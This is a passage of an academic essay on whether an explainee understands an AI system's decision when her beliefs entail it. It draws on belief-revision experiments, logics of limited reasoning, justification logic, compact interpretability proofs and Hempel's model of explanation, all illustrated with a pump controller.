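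People who had learned one or two of the robot's technical terms rated a version shortened to fit those terms higher than the full version on all seven questions. Among people who had learned three terms, the difference was significant on only three questions. The entailment criterion doesn't distinguish between these versions, even though participants rated them differently. Because participants only gave ratings, the short versions may have felt clearer without being better understood.

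### Do people update their beliefs as the rule requires?

When new premises contradict KB_E, DR-Arg's update rule removes only a minimal set of old formulas.

*How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people revise their beliefs minimally. In a typical scenario, participants read that worried people find it difficult to concentrate and that Alice was worried. Then they learned that Alice did not find it difficult to concentrate. Some scenarios had a second rule, for example that worried people have insomnia, and in some of these the new fact contradicted both rules' predictions.

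In the first experiment, 62 people explained the contradiction in their own words. Of the answers that the researchers could classify, 83% implied a change to a rule rather than to the fact that Alice was worried. People might say that she had a good way of coping. In the second experiment, 60 people received an explanation of this kind, supposedly from a trustworthy source, and said which statements they would keep, discard or alter. The researchers classified 86% of these revisions as non-minimal, again mostly because people changed a rule.

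Vasileiou and colleagues call a change to a rule non-minimal because a rule carries more information than a single fact. This is reasonable, but the update rule defines minimality differently. Suppose an operator believes f, v and f∧v→s and then sees that the pump is running. She can restore consistency by dropping any one of the three, and each change is minimal under the update rule. They acknowledge that classical theories of belief base revision treat the rule and the fact as equally good candidates for removal. In the second experiment, they also counted changes to more than two statements as non-minimal, but the published percentage combines these with changes to a single rule.

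The first two experiments are therefore compatible with DR-Arg's update rule. They also suggest how to choose between minimal sets, which the update rule does not specify. Most participants would probably have given up the rule t∧f→¬k and kept the fact t, as the explainee does in the published dialogue.

The third experiment is a better test. Another 60 people read about particular cases instead of general rules. In one scenario, four statements each said that a drink gives a person energy if it contains sugar, with one statement for each pairing of orange juice or cola with Tom or Sarah. Two more statements said that both drinks contain sugar. Participants then learned that the orange juice had not given Tom energy, and that sugary drinks may not give energy to people with metabolic disorders.

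One change is enough to restore consistency here, since a participant can drop either the statement about Tom and orange juice or the one about sugar in the juice. In scenarios of this type, people changed 2.14 statements on average, and 72% of the revisions changed more than one. Across all scenarios, 67% of the revisions made more changes than the minimum the researchers had set. This time the result conflicts with the update rule.

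The extra changes may still have been reasonable. If Tom has a metabolic disorder, cola probably won't give him energy either, so a sensible person would drop both statements about Tom, which makes two changes, close to the average. Participants who reasoned this way removed more than they needed to resolve the contradiction, but only statements they had reason to doubt once they accepted the explanation.

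*Human-Aware Belief Revision*, an earlier paper by Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024), reports that in scenarios with two rules, only one of which had failed, people who received an explanation changed about 1.7 statements on average. Changing one would have been enough.

Khemlani and Johnson-Laird provide independent evidence in *Domino effects in causal contradictions*. Their participants read short stories, for example that David put a book on a shelf, the shelf collapsed and a vase broke. They then learned that David had not put a book on the shelf. Logically, the shelf could still have collapsed and the vase could still have broken. Yet when the first event turned out to be false, participants said in only 25% of cases that a later event had happened. When the three events had no causal connection, such as a creak in a closet and a dripping tap, the figure was 89%. A second experiment with different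 participants gave similar results.

A knowledge base doesn't record which beliefs support others, and the update rule removes a belief only if it takes part in a contradiction. People seem to treat some beliefs as based on others, and they lose confidence in a belief when they give up the beliefs that support it.

This matters more for some explanations than for others. A DR-Arg argument contains all the premises needed for its conclusion, so an operator who keeps f, v and f∧v→s still has beliefs that entail s, whatever other beliefs she drops. A shortest explanation gives her only what she lacks and relies on her old beliefs for the rest. If she hears only that the valve is closed, and this makes her doubt her beliefs about the controller, she may drop f∧v→s, and then s doesn't follow from her beliefs.

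The success theorem assumes that people accept what an explainer tells them, but none of these experiments tested this. In the first, the instructions presented the contradicting fact as certainly true, and in the second, the explanation came from a trustworthy source. The participants were also revising their own beliefs about drinks and worried people. People may well revise more cautiously when, as in DR-Arg, they are only correcting their idea of what a machine has recorded.

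### Finding out what a person believes

To test the entailment criterion on people, researchers would have to find out what is in each person's KB_E, determine whether it entails the claim, and compare the result with a separate test of understanding.

The obvious way to find out what someone believes is to ask. For the pump, three questions would be enough: whether the tank is full, whether the valve is closed, and whether the controller stops the pump when both are true. Finding out everything an operator believes would take far longer. Apart from differences in wording, a knowledge base is determined by which truth assignments it allows. In the worst case, each assignment needs its own yes-or-no question, which means eight questions for three atoms and 1,024 for ten. Questions can also give away the answer. A trainee who is asked whether the controller stops the pump when the tank is full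 and the valve is closed may guess that it does.

A dialogue provides some of this information. Under DR-Arg's rules, if the operator asks why the valve counts as closed, v must be missing from KB_E. If she objects that the override is on, she must think the controller's knowledge includes o. Silence is harder to interpret, because a real person may stop asking out of boredom or embarrassment.

Vasileiou's dissertation describes a method from planning research in which the user names plans she would have expected, and the system looks for simplified versions of its own model that are consistent with those plans. This can work when the user knows less than the system, but it has no obvious place for a belief such as o→¬s, which is not a simplified piece of the controller's model.

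*Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2025) presents a method called Persona, which starts by giving every assignment the same probability. After each argument, Persona converts the user's confidence in it into a probability p, using a curve that corrects for people's tendency to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. It then rescales the probabilities of the assignments that make the argument's premises true so that they add up to p, and the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1 − p.

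With the three atoms f, v and s, each of the eight assignments starts with probability 0.125. Suppose the controller puts forward f, v and f∧v→s, and the operator's confidence in this argument is 0.6. Tang and colleagues convert 0.6 to p = 0.67 in an example with particular settings for the curve. Only one assignment makes all three premises true, so its probability rises to 0.67, and the other seven share the remaining 0.33. The probabilities of the assignments in which s is true add up to 0.81, which is the estimate of the probability that the operator gives to s. Suppose she then replies that the valve is open, which makes v false, with p = 0.9. The four assignments in which v is false now share 0.9, the other four share 0.1, and the estimate for s falls to about 0.54.

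To test Persona, Tang and colleagues had an AI assistant argue with people about whether a fictional venue would suit a company event. In each of up to five rounds, participants rated their confidence in the assistant's argument, picked one of three counterarguments, and ranked four views of the venue. The analysis covers 184 of the 200 people recruited. They report that Persona did better than earlier argumentation-based methods. They fitted its curve to individuals by comparing its rankings with the participants' own, so they again judged correctness by what people said when asked.

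Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024) presented an earlier version of the method in *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues*. It relied on the user's trust in the agent's arguments and her certainty about her own. They report that this version increased participants' trust and satisfaction. This is encouraging, but people can trust a system that has the wrong idea of what they believe.

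An explainer that has only probabilities can't simply say whether KB_E entails s, so *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* looks for explanations that make the claim more probable. The explainer also has to consider whether the person will accept the explanation. In one of the paper's examples, the claim would be certain if she accepted the explanation, but given what she already believes, the explanation has a probability of less than 0.1.

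Persona also assumes that people see what follows from their beliefs. Since s is true in every assignment that makes f, v and f∧v→s true, the estimate for s can never be lower than the estimate for the three premises together. Persona therefore cannot represent an operator who is sure of all three premises but has not noticed that the pump must stop.

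## What if people do not see what their beliefs entail?

By the entailment criterion, an operator whose beliefs entail that the pump stops understands that it stops, even if she has never noticed the entailment. This reflects an idealisation called logical omniscience. *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief* describes agents in standard epistemic logic (the formal study of knowledge and belief) as believing every logical truth and everything that follows from their beliefs.

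*Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) traces the problem to a 1962 book by the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. The problem comes from the usual way logicians model knowledge, which is described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic*. An agent knows φ if φ is true in every world that she considers possible. An operator who is sure of f, v and the rule has ruled out every world in which any of them is false. The pump stops in all the remaining worlds, so she knows that it stops, even if she has never thought about it. The entailment criterion also credits her with understanding, again without requiring any thought.

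### Theorems and neural networks

This looks harmless in the pump example because the inference is easy. It looks worse when we extend the criterion to first-order logic, which adds "every" and "some" to the connectives. Under the extended criterion, a pupil who accepts the axioms of arithmetic understands every theorem that follows from them. One of these is that every whole number is the sum of four squares, which mathematicians did not prove until 1770.

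Neural networks raise the same problem. To get a network's output, a computer multiplies the inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and repeats this many times. The weights, the input and the rules of arithmetic therefore entail the output. By the entailment criterion, anyone who has the file of weights and knows arithmetic understands everything the network does with a given input. But engineers who have this file often can't explain the outputs, which is a large part of why explainable AI exists.

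A defender of the criterion can reply that it was meant for only one kind of confusion. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) gives two common reasons why a user can't follow an agent's decision: she may lack knowledge of the task, or she may be unable to work out the consequences of what she knows. Model reconciliation deals with the first. For example, a new warehouse employee wonders why a robot keeps making detours to one spot. If he doesn't know that the robot recharges there, someone can tell him. If he knows all the relevant facts and still can't work out why the detours are useful, his model already matches the robot's and there is nothing to reconcile. The reply is fair, but it makes the entailment criterion a test of whether someone has enough information, which is less than a definition of understanding.

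### How hard is it to check entailment?

Deciding whether a propositional knowledge base entails a formula is coNP-complete. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a machine can check quickly. For entailment, that proof is a counterexample, a single row of the truth table. "Complete" means that every other problem in coNP can be translated quickly into this one, so a fast method for checking entailment would give a fast method for all of them. No known method runs in polynomial time, which means within some fixed power of the size of the input. In first-order logic, no algorithm can decide every case, however long it runs.

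These facts are hard to reconcile with the traditional view that a valid conclusion adds no information to its premises. If s is already contained in f, v and f∧v→s, it is odd that deriving such conclusions can take so much work. D'Agostino and Floridi (2009) call this a scandal in the title of their paper, *The enduring scandal of deduction*, and propose a logic in response, which is discussed below.

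Complexity results describe how the work grows with problem size in the worst case. We can infer little from them about an operator with three beliefs, and people miss some entailments even with so few.

### Which inferences people make and miss

Psychologists have mostly studied inferences from a single "if" sentence. The table illustrates each inference with the simpler rule "If the tank is full, the pump stops". The percentages show how often people accepted the conclusion.

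| Inference | Pump version | Valid? | Wang and Shi | Attridge and Inglis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | The tank is full, so the pump stops. | yes | 90% | about 100% |
| Modus tollens | The pump is running, so the tank is not full. | yes | 63% | about 60% |
| Affirming the consequent | The pump stops, so the tank is full. | no | 78% | about 75% |
| Denying the antecedent | The tank is not full, so the pump is running. | no | 59% | about 55% |

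The first set of figures comes from *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (Wang and Shi, 2025), which collected 710 yes-or-no answers from adults fluent in English. These figures pool plain sentences with versions about what is possible or certain. The second set comes from a summary of earlier research in *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills* (Attridge and Inglis, 2013). The two sets agree closely. *Is clinical, musculoskeletal pain associated with poorer logical reasoning?* reports 94% for modus ponens and 59% for modus tollens, with only two questions on each.

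Wang and Shi also tested "or". Participants might read that Jane is watching a show or John is reading a book, and that Jane isn't watching a show. In questions of this form, 69% agreed that they could infer the other half, here that John is reading a book.

Nearly everyone draws the conclusion in modus ponens, but roughly four people in ten miss it in modus tollens. An operator looking for a fault would use modus tollens all the time. If she sees that the tank is full and the pump is running, her beliefs {f, ¬s, f∧v→s} entail that the valve is open. By the entailment criterion she understands this at once, but many real operators would not.

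One explanation for the gap is that modus tollens takes more steps. To reach the conclusion by modus ponens, a person has to suppose that the tank is full, infer that the pump stops, notice that this contradicts what she sees, and drop the supposition.

However, some of these errors may not be errors of reasoning. Many people take "if" to mean "if and only if", and on that reading all four inferences in the table are valid. Someone who reads the rule this way has a different formula in her knowledge base from the one the researchers wrote down, and she may be drawing exactly the conclusions that her formula entails. Others treat the rule as irrelevant when the tank is not full, so modus tollens doesn't obviously follow for them. Attridge and Inglis tested students before and after a year of studying either mathematics or English literature, and the mathematics students moved towards this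 second reading rather than the logician's. Nobody can say that an operator has missed an entailment without knowing what she took the rule to mean.

Other studies show that how well people see what follows depends on the difficulty of the problem and the time they have. In *A New Look to a Classic Issue*, secondary-school pupils solved 89% of the deductive problems that require keeping only one possibility in mind, but only 40% of those that require several. In *Conflict detection with invalid inferences*, people who had to answer quickly accepted 63% of valid conclusions and 62% of invalid ones, so their answers barely depended on whether the conclusion followed.

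We might also expect people to do worse as proofs get longer, but there is little evidence on this. *JustLogic* (2025) gave 18 people seven questions each and found no measurable fall in accuracy with the size of the proof, though the sample was too small to settle the matter. All these participants also had the premises in front of them, whereas an operator may have learned the rule in training two years ago and read the gauge this morning.

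### Repairs and what they cost

Logicians have proposed many ways to model agents who do not see everything their beliefs entail. Halpern and Pucella (2007), in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, compare four families of these models and find that all four can describe the same states of mind in some settings but not in others, particularly when the models include probabilities. The crudest family lists what the agent believes. An operator then understands s only if s is on her list, so understanding is no longer connected to reasoning. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* describes the general task as balancing idealisation against the abilities of the agents being modelled.

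**Explicit and implicit belief.** In 1984 Hector Levesque distinguished an agent's explicit beliefs, which she actually holds, from her implicit beliefs, which are everything that follows from the explicit ones. To keep explicit beliefs from including all their consequences, Levesque tested them against "situations" as well as ordinary worlds. In a situation, a sentence can be true, false, neither or both. Suppose that in some situation f is both true and false, v is true, and s is not true. The rule f∧v→s amounts to "not f, or not v, or s", so it is true there because f is false. The operator can therefore explicitly believe f, v and the rule without explicitly believing s.

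Levesque's account does block omniscience, but it is odd about which inferences it requires. Agents need not draw modus ponens, which nearly everyone does. Yet an operator who explicitly believes that the tank is full must also explicitly believe that the tank is full or contains milk, which is the sort of clutter Harman thought people sensibly avoid.

**Awareness.** Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed that an agent explicitly believes a formula when she implicitly believes it and is aware of it. She can be aware of any set of formulas. She therefore doesn't explicitly believe the claim about milk if she has never thought of it.

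The awareness approach helps much less with explanation, because people are aware of what they ask about. Suppose the operator believes f, v and the rule, and asks the controller whether the pump is going to stop (s). She is aware of s and her beliefs entail it, so she counts as explicitly believing it before the controller has answered. We could say that she isn't aware of s in the right sense until she has worked it out, but then we would have to know what she has worked out before we could fill in her awareness set, so we couldn't use the theory to find out.

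Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability in a Logic of Awareness*, point to another problem. Modus ponens still applies to all of an agent's implicit beliefs, and it can produce conclusions that should not count as explicit knowledge. Suppose the operator's implicit beliefs include f, v, f→x and x∧v→s, where x is the controller's internal flag, which she has never heard of. These beliefs entail s only through x, yet she counts as knowing s explicitly because she is aware of s. Kubono and Tojo respond by making the worlds that an agent can tell apart depend on what she is aware of.

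Kurt Konolige gave each agent a set of starting beliefs and her own inference rules, which may leave out some valid ones. The agent believes whatever she can derive from those beliefs with her rules. This is the easiest repair to fit to the psychology of reasoning, since we can give an agent modus ponens and withhold modus tollens. But she can still apply her rules as often as she likes, so she believes every conclusion she can reach by modus ponens, whether it takes five steps or five million.

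We also have to find out which rules she has. A 60% acceptance rate for modus tollens could mean that six people in ten have the rule and the rest don't, which fits the model, or that everyone uses it about six times in ten, which doesn't.

**Depth-bounded logic.** D'Agostino and Floridi distinguish information that an agent holds from virtual information, which she has to suppose for the sake of argument. They limit how deeply she may nest her suppositions. *A Logic-based Tractable Approximation of Probability* (2022) explains that an agent at depth 0 uses only information she holds, an agent at depth k may nest up to k suppositions, and an agent with no limit can use all of classical logic.

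Suppose the operator doesn't know whether the valve is open, but knows that the pump stops if the valve is closed (v→s) and also stops if it is open (¬v→s). At depth 0, she can't apply either rule, because she knows neither v nor ¬v. At depth 1, she can suppose v and get s, then suppose ¬v and get s again, so she can conclude that the pump stops. If the outcome also depended on the override, with a separate rule for each of the four combinations, she would have to make a second supposition inside the first.

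Fixing the depth makes entailment faster to check. A machine can do it in polynomial time at any fixed depth, although the work grows with the depth. At the basic level, the time grows only with the square of the size of the problem. Depth is also a plausible reason people find entailments hard to see, given how badly the pupils did when they had to consider several possibilities.

The theory still doesn't match how people reason, though. It puts modus ponens, modus tollens and the inference from "A or B" and "not A" to B at the basic level and treats them as equally easy, but Wang and Shi's participants scored 90%, 63% and 69% on them, respectively. The theory also limits the depth of reasoning but not its length. An engineer can write out a neural network's arithmetic as a vast circuit of "and", "or" and "not", and anyone who knows the input can then calculate the output gate by gate without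 supposing anything. So by the theory's definition, an agent at depth 0 who has the weights still understands every output.

### Following every step

Luo, Studer and Dastani (2023), in *Providing personalized Explanations*, take a different approach and define what it is to understand an explanation, inferences included. They use justification logic, which keeps track of an agent's reasons along with her beliefs. Let t : F mean that the explainee uses t to justify F. The terms that can stand in for t are of three kinds:

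- A constant is a justification that needs no further analysis.
- A variable marks a justification that she doesn't have.
- A compound s·t applies s, which justifies an implication, to t, which justifies the "if" part.

A ground term is a term without variables. An explanation is a tree of formulas that starts from hypotheses and derives each other formula from the ones directly before it. For each derived formula, Luo and colleagues build a "derived term" that records how well the explainee can justify it. Suppose the explanation derives B from A₁, …, Aₙ.

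1. If she has a ground term d that justifies the step A₁→(…→(Aₙ→B)…), the derived term for B is d·t₁·…·tₙ. Each tᵢ is her justification for Aᵢ, or a variable if Aᵢ is a hypothesis that she can't justify. If Aᵢ is itself a derived formula, tᵢ is its derived term.
2. If she can't justify the step, the derived term for B is a variable.

She understands the explanation if and only if the derived term for its final claim is ground. Luo and colleagues prove that the term is ground exactly when she can justify every hypothesis and every step.

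They illustrate the definition with an explanation that goes from A to B and from B to C. For the pump, let A be "the float in the tank is at the top", B "the relay is open" and C "the pump stops". An operator who can justify A (with t), the first step (with d_AB) and the second step (with d_BC) gets this derived term for C:

d_BC·(d_AB·t)

It contains no variables, so she understands the explanation. Now suppose she has no idea what a float has to do with a relay. She can't justify the step from A to B, so a variable x_AB takes the place of everything up to B:

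d_BC·x_AB

She no longer understands the explanation, although she can see the float and knows what an open relay does. The explainer can fill the gap with a second explanation, from A to D and from D to B, where D is "the float is pressing a switch". If she can justify both of these smaller steps, she has a ground term for B, which she substitutes for the variable:

d_BC·(d_DB·(d_AD·t))

Now she understands why C follows. All she needed was a stepping stone.

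The explainer uses the explainee's feedback to find where the stepping stone has to go. The explainee marks each formula 1 if she can follow the explanation up to that point and 0 if she can't. In the example she marks A with 1 and B and C with 0, so the trouble must be in the step from A to B. She can't make this complaint in DR-Arg, where she can query a premise but not an inference. If there are several explanations, the explainer picks the one with the fewest parts that the explainee might be unable to justify, and breaks ties by choosing the one with fewer steps.

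There is also a guarantee that the conversation can end with the explainee able to justify the claim. It assumes that her feedback is truthful and, unlike DR-Arg's success theorem, requires that the explainer know an explanation she understands.

In *Tailoring Explanations Through Conversation*, an extended version of the paper, Luo, Studer and Dastani add that someone can have a justification for the claim without having understood the explanation. If a colleague has told the operator that the pump stops, the operator has a justification for s that doesn't involve floats or relays. The entailment criterion doesn't distinguish this from understanding the explanation.

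The definition still relies on some idealisation. The models contain an ordinary belief operator alongside the justifications, and it is still closed under entailment. The person at the pump therefore still "believes" everything that follows from her beliefs, even though she can't justify all of it.

The other problem is that the definition ignores how long an explanation is. Luo and colleagues deliberately drop the usual rule that anyone who can justify F→G and F can also justify G, because agents with limited powers may not put the two together, which is why they need explanations. But the derived term combines all the steps of an explanation for them, however many there are. A printout could list every multiplication and addition a network performs in classifying an X-ray. A patient schoolchild who had reason to trust the list of weights could justify each line. By this definition, the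 child would understand the explanation and therefore why the network classified the X-ray as it did.

### When nobody finds the connection

*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) treats explanation as a search limited by time. The explainer's knowledge is a network of N_R concepts, one of which needs explaining. The explainee shares N_K of the others, but neither side knows which. The explainer tries one concept after another until they find a shared one, then connects it to the concept that needs explaining. A doctor might understand a statistical model that combines many decision trees if the explanation started from the practice of seeking second opinions, but the engineer explaining it may never think of that.

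In the simplest version, every concept connects directly to every other, and the expected number of attempts is

N_R / (N_K + 1)

If one of 100 concepts is shared, the search takes 50 attempts on average. With four shared concepts it takes 20, and with nine it takes 10. The first few shared concepts therefore shorten the search the most.

Each attempt also takes effort, and the two parties don't know how much they have in common. Suppose they start by considering every amount of overlap equally likely. The first attempt then has a 1 in 2 chance of success. If it fails, they should lower their estimate of the overlap, which makes the chance 1 in 3 for the second attempt and 1 in 4 for the third. (The paper gives a more complicated figure for the second attempt, but its own updating rule gives 1 in 3.) If success is worth 10 and the effort of each attempt is equivalent to 3, the expected gains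 are 5, 3.3 and 2.5, so they should give up after two failures. But if they actually share ten of the 99 possible starting points, the first two attempts will both miss about 81% of the time, and the parties will give up even though ten starting points would have worked.

Confidence can prolong the search. In one simulation, the two parties were fairly sure that they shared about ten of 300 concepts. Early failures raised the expected benefit of another attempt for a while, because fewer concepts were left to check.

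Truong and colleagues conclude that people will sometimes have to trust an AI system because a genuine explanation can't be found in time, even if everyone is honest and rational. Their model illustrates well the difference between entailment, where a connection exists, and derivation, where somebody has found it. But it puts all the difficulty on the explainer's side, because Truong and colleagues assume that the explainee can follow and will accept any path from a shared concept to the target, however long.

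### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses the length of a proof to measure how well someone understands a neural network. Anyone can prove how accurate a network is by running it on every possible input and counting the mistakes, which takes no understanding of the network. Someone who knows how it works should be able to prove something similar with much less computation.

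Gross and colleagues trained 151 small networks to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and give the largest. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. They found that the networks attend more to larger numbers, giving each number roughly 3.4 times as much attention as the one just below it, and copy whatever they attend to. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

They used these findings to write shorter proofs of a lower bound on a network's accuracy. The cubic proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers, because the network's structure guarantees that if it gets the relevant ones correct, it also gets the more mixed sequences correct. The sub-cubic proofs take further shortcuts, such as grouping numbers well below the largest one and assuming the worst case for them.

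| Proof | Computation needed | Accuracy proved, on average | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ operations | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ operations | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ operations | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

The last column is roughly the number of facts about the network that the proof has to look up because nobody has explained them. The cubic proof needs about four million times less computation than brute force and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy.

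All three proofs have the same premises (the weights and the rules of arithmetic), so the entailment criterion doesn't distinguish between them. Requiring someone to carry out the derivation doesn't help, because the brute-force proof is a complete derivation, and a person who ran it would know exactly how accurate the network is without any idea of how it finds the largest number. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) makes the same objection to an earlier analysis of a network that does modular addition. The earlier analysis described one part of the network by listing all the inputs, which compressed nothing.

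The measure has to be how much a proof establishes for its length, not length alone, because proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no work. One shortcut in the sub-cubic proofs relies on the fact that some quantities inside the network barely vary. Without this shortcut, a proof of about the same length guarantees an accuracy of only 34.9% instead of 70.2%. This is decent evidence that knowing the mechanism helps a short proof establish more. Gross and colleagues also found tighter bounds for networks that matched their simplified description more closely.

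The approach has been hard to scale up. In the proof, researchers have to treat whatever they can't explain as noise that does as much damage as possible, and these worst cases multiply from one part of the network to the next. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues applied compact proofs to another family of small networks in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), and a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for the same length of proof. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to build such proofs automatically with a crosscoder, a tool that breaks down the activity in many layers of a network into a common set of features. The method gives informative bounds for single layers of a small story-writing model, but the errors for the whole model are still so large that the bound is worthless.

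Explaining a network's accuracy is also different from explaining a single output. The operator could have a proof that the pump controller makes the right decision 95% of the time and still not know why it stopped the pump this morning.

Even a compact proof can be far too long for a person to follow. The sub-cubic proofs take about two million operations, so any understanding belongs to the researchers who designed the shortcuts, and others don't gain it by checking the arithmetic. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) scores explanations by the length of their descriptions rather than their proofs, and acknowledges that standard complexity measures model humans poorly because they assume unlimited computing capacity.

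## Does it matter which beliefs entail the claim?

Five people are in the control room just after the pump has stopped. The controller stopped the pump because the tank is full and the outlet valve is closed. When the pump stopped, a warning light came on (l stands for "the light is on"). The controller also stops the pump if the motor overheats (h), but today the motor is cool.

| Person | Beliefs | How they came by them |
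|---|---|---|
| Ruth | f, v, f∧v→s | She has read the tank gauge and the valve indicator, and she knows the rule. |
| Tim | s | A colleague told him that the pump had stopped. |
| Lena | l, l→s | She can see the light and knows that it comes on only when the pump stops. |
| Hugo | h, h→s | He wrongly thinks the motor overheated, and he knows what a hot motor does. |
| Cora | v, ¬v | The logbook has the valve closed, a colleague told her it was open, and she believes both. |

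All five sets of beliefs entail s, so by the entailment criterion all five people understand that the pump stops. Tim's set entails s because every formula entails itself, and Cora's does because an inconsistent set entails everything. But if someone asked them why the pump stopped, only Ruth could give the right answer. Tim could give no reason, Lena could only explain how she can tell that it stopped, and Hugo would blame the motor. Cora's beliefs also entail that the pump is running.

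DR-Arg, the dialogue method of Vasileiou and colleagues, requires an argument to have consistent premises and no unnecessary ones. This excludes Cora. The other four pass because their premises are consistent and removing any premise would leave them without an argument for s.

The similarity score Σ does better. If the controller's knowledge base is {f, v, f∧v→s}, Ruth scores 1, Tim 0.25, and Lena and Hugo 0.20. However, shared formulas raise Σ even when they don't explain the decision, so Lena's score would rise to 0.62 if the controller's knowledge base also contained l and l→s.

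### Asking why about a known fact

Someone who can hear that the pump has stopped already believes s, so if KB_E holds her own beliefs, then by the criterion she has nothing left to understand. But people usually ask "why?" about something they already know. Participants in the Roomie study, for example, asked "Why are you disconnected?" because they could see that the robot was offline.

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, distinguished explanation from prediction by timing. We explain an event when we know it has happened and then find premises that entail it, and we predict it when we derive it from such premises before it happens. They thought that the same argument could serve either purpose. In their terms, a person whose beliefs have come to entail s has become able to predict s, but someone standing beside a silent pump wants an explanation.

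Knowing the fact also makes it too easy to count as understanding other claims. Suppose a trainee has read both dials and heard the pump stop, so his beliefs are {f, v, s}. They entail the rule f∧v→s, because a conditional is true whenever its "then" part is true. He therefore counts as understanding a rule he has never heard of. He also counts as understanding that if the tank contains milk, the pump stops.

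Carl Hempel met a similar problem when he extended his theory to explanations that only make an outcome probable, as Salmon recounts in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*. Penicillin usually cures a streptococcus infection quickly, which seems to explain why a patient, John Jones, recovered quickly. But if Jones had a resistant strain, penicillin made a quick recovery unlikely. Since an extra premise can reverse the probabilities, the standard advice is to use all the available evidence. But when we explain Jones's recovery, that evidence includes his recovery, which makes the penicillin superfluous. Hempel had to replace the advice with a weaker rule that made an exception for this case.

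The best defence of the entailment criterion is that KB_E in DR-Arg holds only what the explainee believes the controller knows. She can hear that the pump has stopped while KB_E is still {f, f∧v→s}, which doesn't entail s. She can then sensibly ask what the controller knew that she has missed. The controller answers with its actual reasons, f, v and f∧v→s, and by the end of the dialogue she has an argument for s.

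This deals with the cases of Tim and the trainee, as long as someone keeps the observation out of both knowledge bases. Suppose the controller's knowledge base contains l and l→s, perhaps because the controller also monitors the light. Then {l, l→s} is an argument for s. For simplicity, Vasileiou and colleagues have each side prefer the argument with the fewest premises. The argument from the light has two premises and the argument from the real reasons has three, so the controller would answer that the pump stopped because the light is on. If the controller also logs s, then {s} is an argument with only one premise, and the controller would answer that the pump stopped because it stopped. The operator can't repeat her question, since the rules allow her to query each formula only once.

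The defence doesn't help with Hugo. Suppose he thinks the controller has recorded an overheated motor. Then h and h→s are in his picture of the controller's knowledge, and KB_E entails s. A DR-Arg dialogue has to open with a question about something that KB_E does not entail, so Hugo cannot ask why the pump stopped. The method would correct his mistake if it had led him to expect the pump to keep running, but it led him to the right conclusion, so nobody finds out about it.

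### Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions

Hempel and Oppenheim did not think that entailment was enough for an explanation. One of their examples is a mercury thermometer in hot water. The mercury first drops a little and then rises quickly, because the glass warms and expands before the mercury does, and mercury expands more than glass. This explanation combines particular facts about the thermometer with general laws about heat. They called the sentences that do the explaining the explanans, and they set four conditions:

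1. The explanans entails the explanandum.
2. It contains general laws, and the derivation needs them.
3. It has empirical content, meaning that observation or experiment could test it.
4. It is true.

Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model, where "nomological" means roughly "involving laws".

The second condition rules out Tim, whose only belief is the fact itself, and Cora, who uses no law. It also rules out the trainee if a general rule must cover occasions other than the present one. His beliefs entail that if the tank is full and the valve is closed *now*, the pump stops now, but not that the pump stops *whenever* the tank is full and the valve is closed.

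It is less clear that a rule about one machine is a law. Hempel contrasted the law that gases expand when heated under constant pressure with the generalization that every member of the Greensbury School Board in 1964 was bald, which might be true by coincidence. The law can explain why a gas expanded, but the generalization can't explain why a particular member was bald. The controller's rule isn't a coincidence, since engineers designed the controller to follow it, but it applies to a single pump and a maintenance override suspends it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* points out that biology and economics depend on generalizations that have exceptions and limited scope. Some philosophers count these as laws, and others say that they can explain without being laws. Ruth could use her rule on either view.

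The fourth condition rules out Hugo. Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring only that the explanans be well supported by the evidence, a condition Hugo might have met if a faulty thermometer had misled him. They rejected the idea because an explanation would then stop being correct if later evidence counted against it. They thought it more natural to say that such an explanation had never been correct.

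The truth condition needs care when the thing being explained is a machine's decision. If the level sensor has jammed and the tank is half empty, f is false, yet "the controller stopped the pump because it had recorded the tank as full" may still be correct. That explanation requires the controller to have recorded f, but it doesn't require f to be true. Ruth's list would therefore need a formula about the recording in place of f.

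Lena meets all four conditions. Her premises are true and testable, they entail s, and we can generalize l→s to "whenever the light is on, the pump has stopped".

### The flagpole, the barometer and the warning light

Critics in the late 1950s and the 1960s found many cases like Lena's. The best known is Sylvain Bromberger's flagpole. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre flagpole casts a 10-metre shadow. We can derive the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the law that light travels in straight lines, and this derivation explains the shadow's length. We can also derive the height of the pole from the length of the shadow and the same angle and law, but nobody thinks the pole is 10 metres tall because of its shadow.

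Lena's inference from the light to the pump runs from an effect back to its cause, like the inference from the shadow to the pole. A barometer shows a different problem. Suppose a storm always follows a sharp drop in the barometer's reading. We can then derive the storm from the drop, but the drop doesn't explain the storm, because a change in the atmosphere causes both. A second light would be like the barometer if an engineer connected it directly to the level sensor and the valve, so that it came on a moment before the pump stopped.

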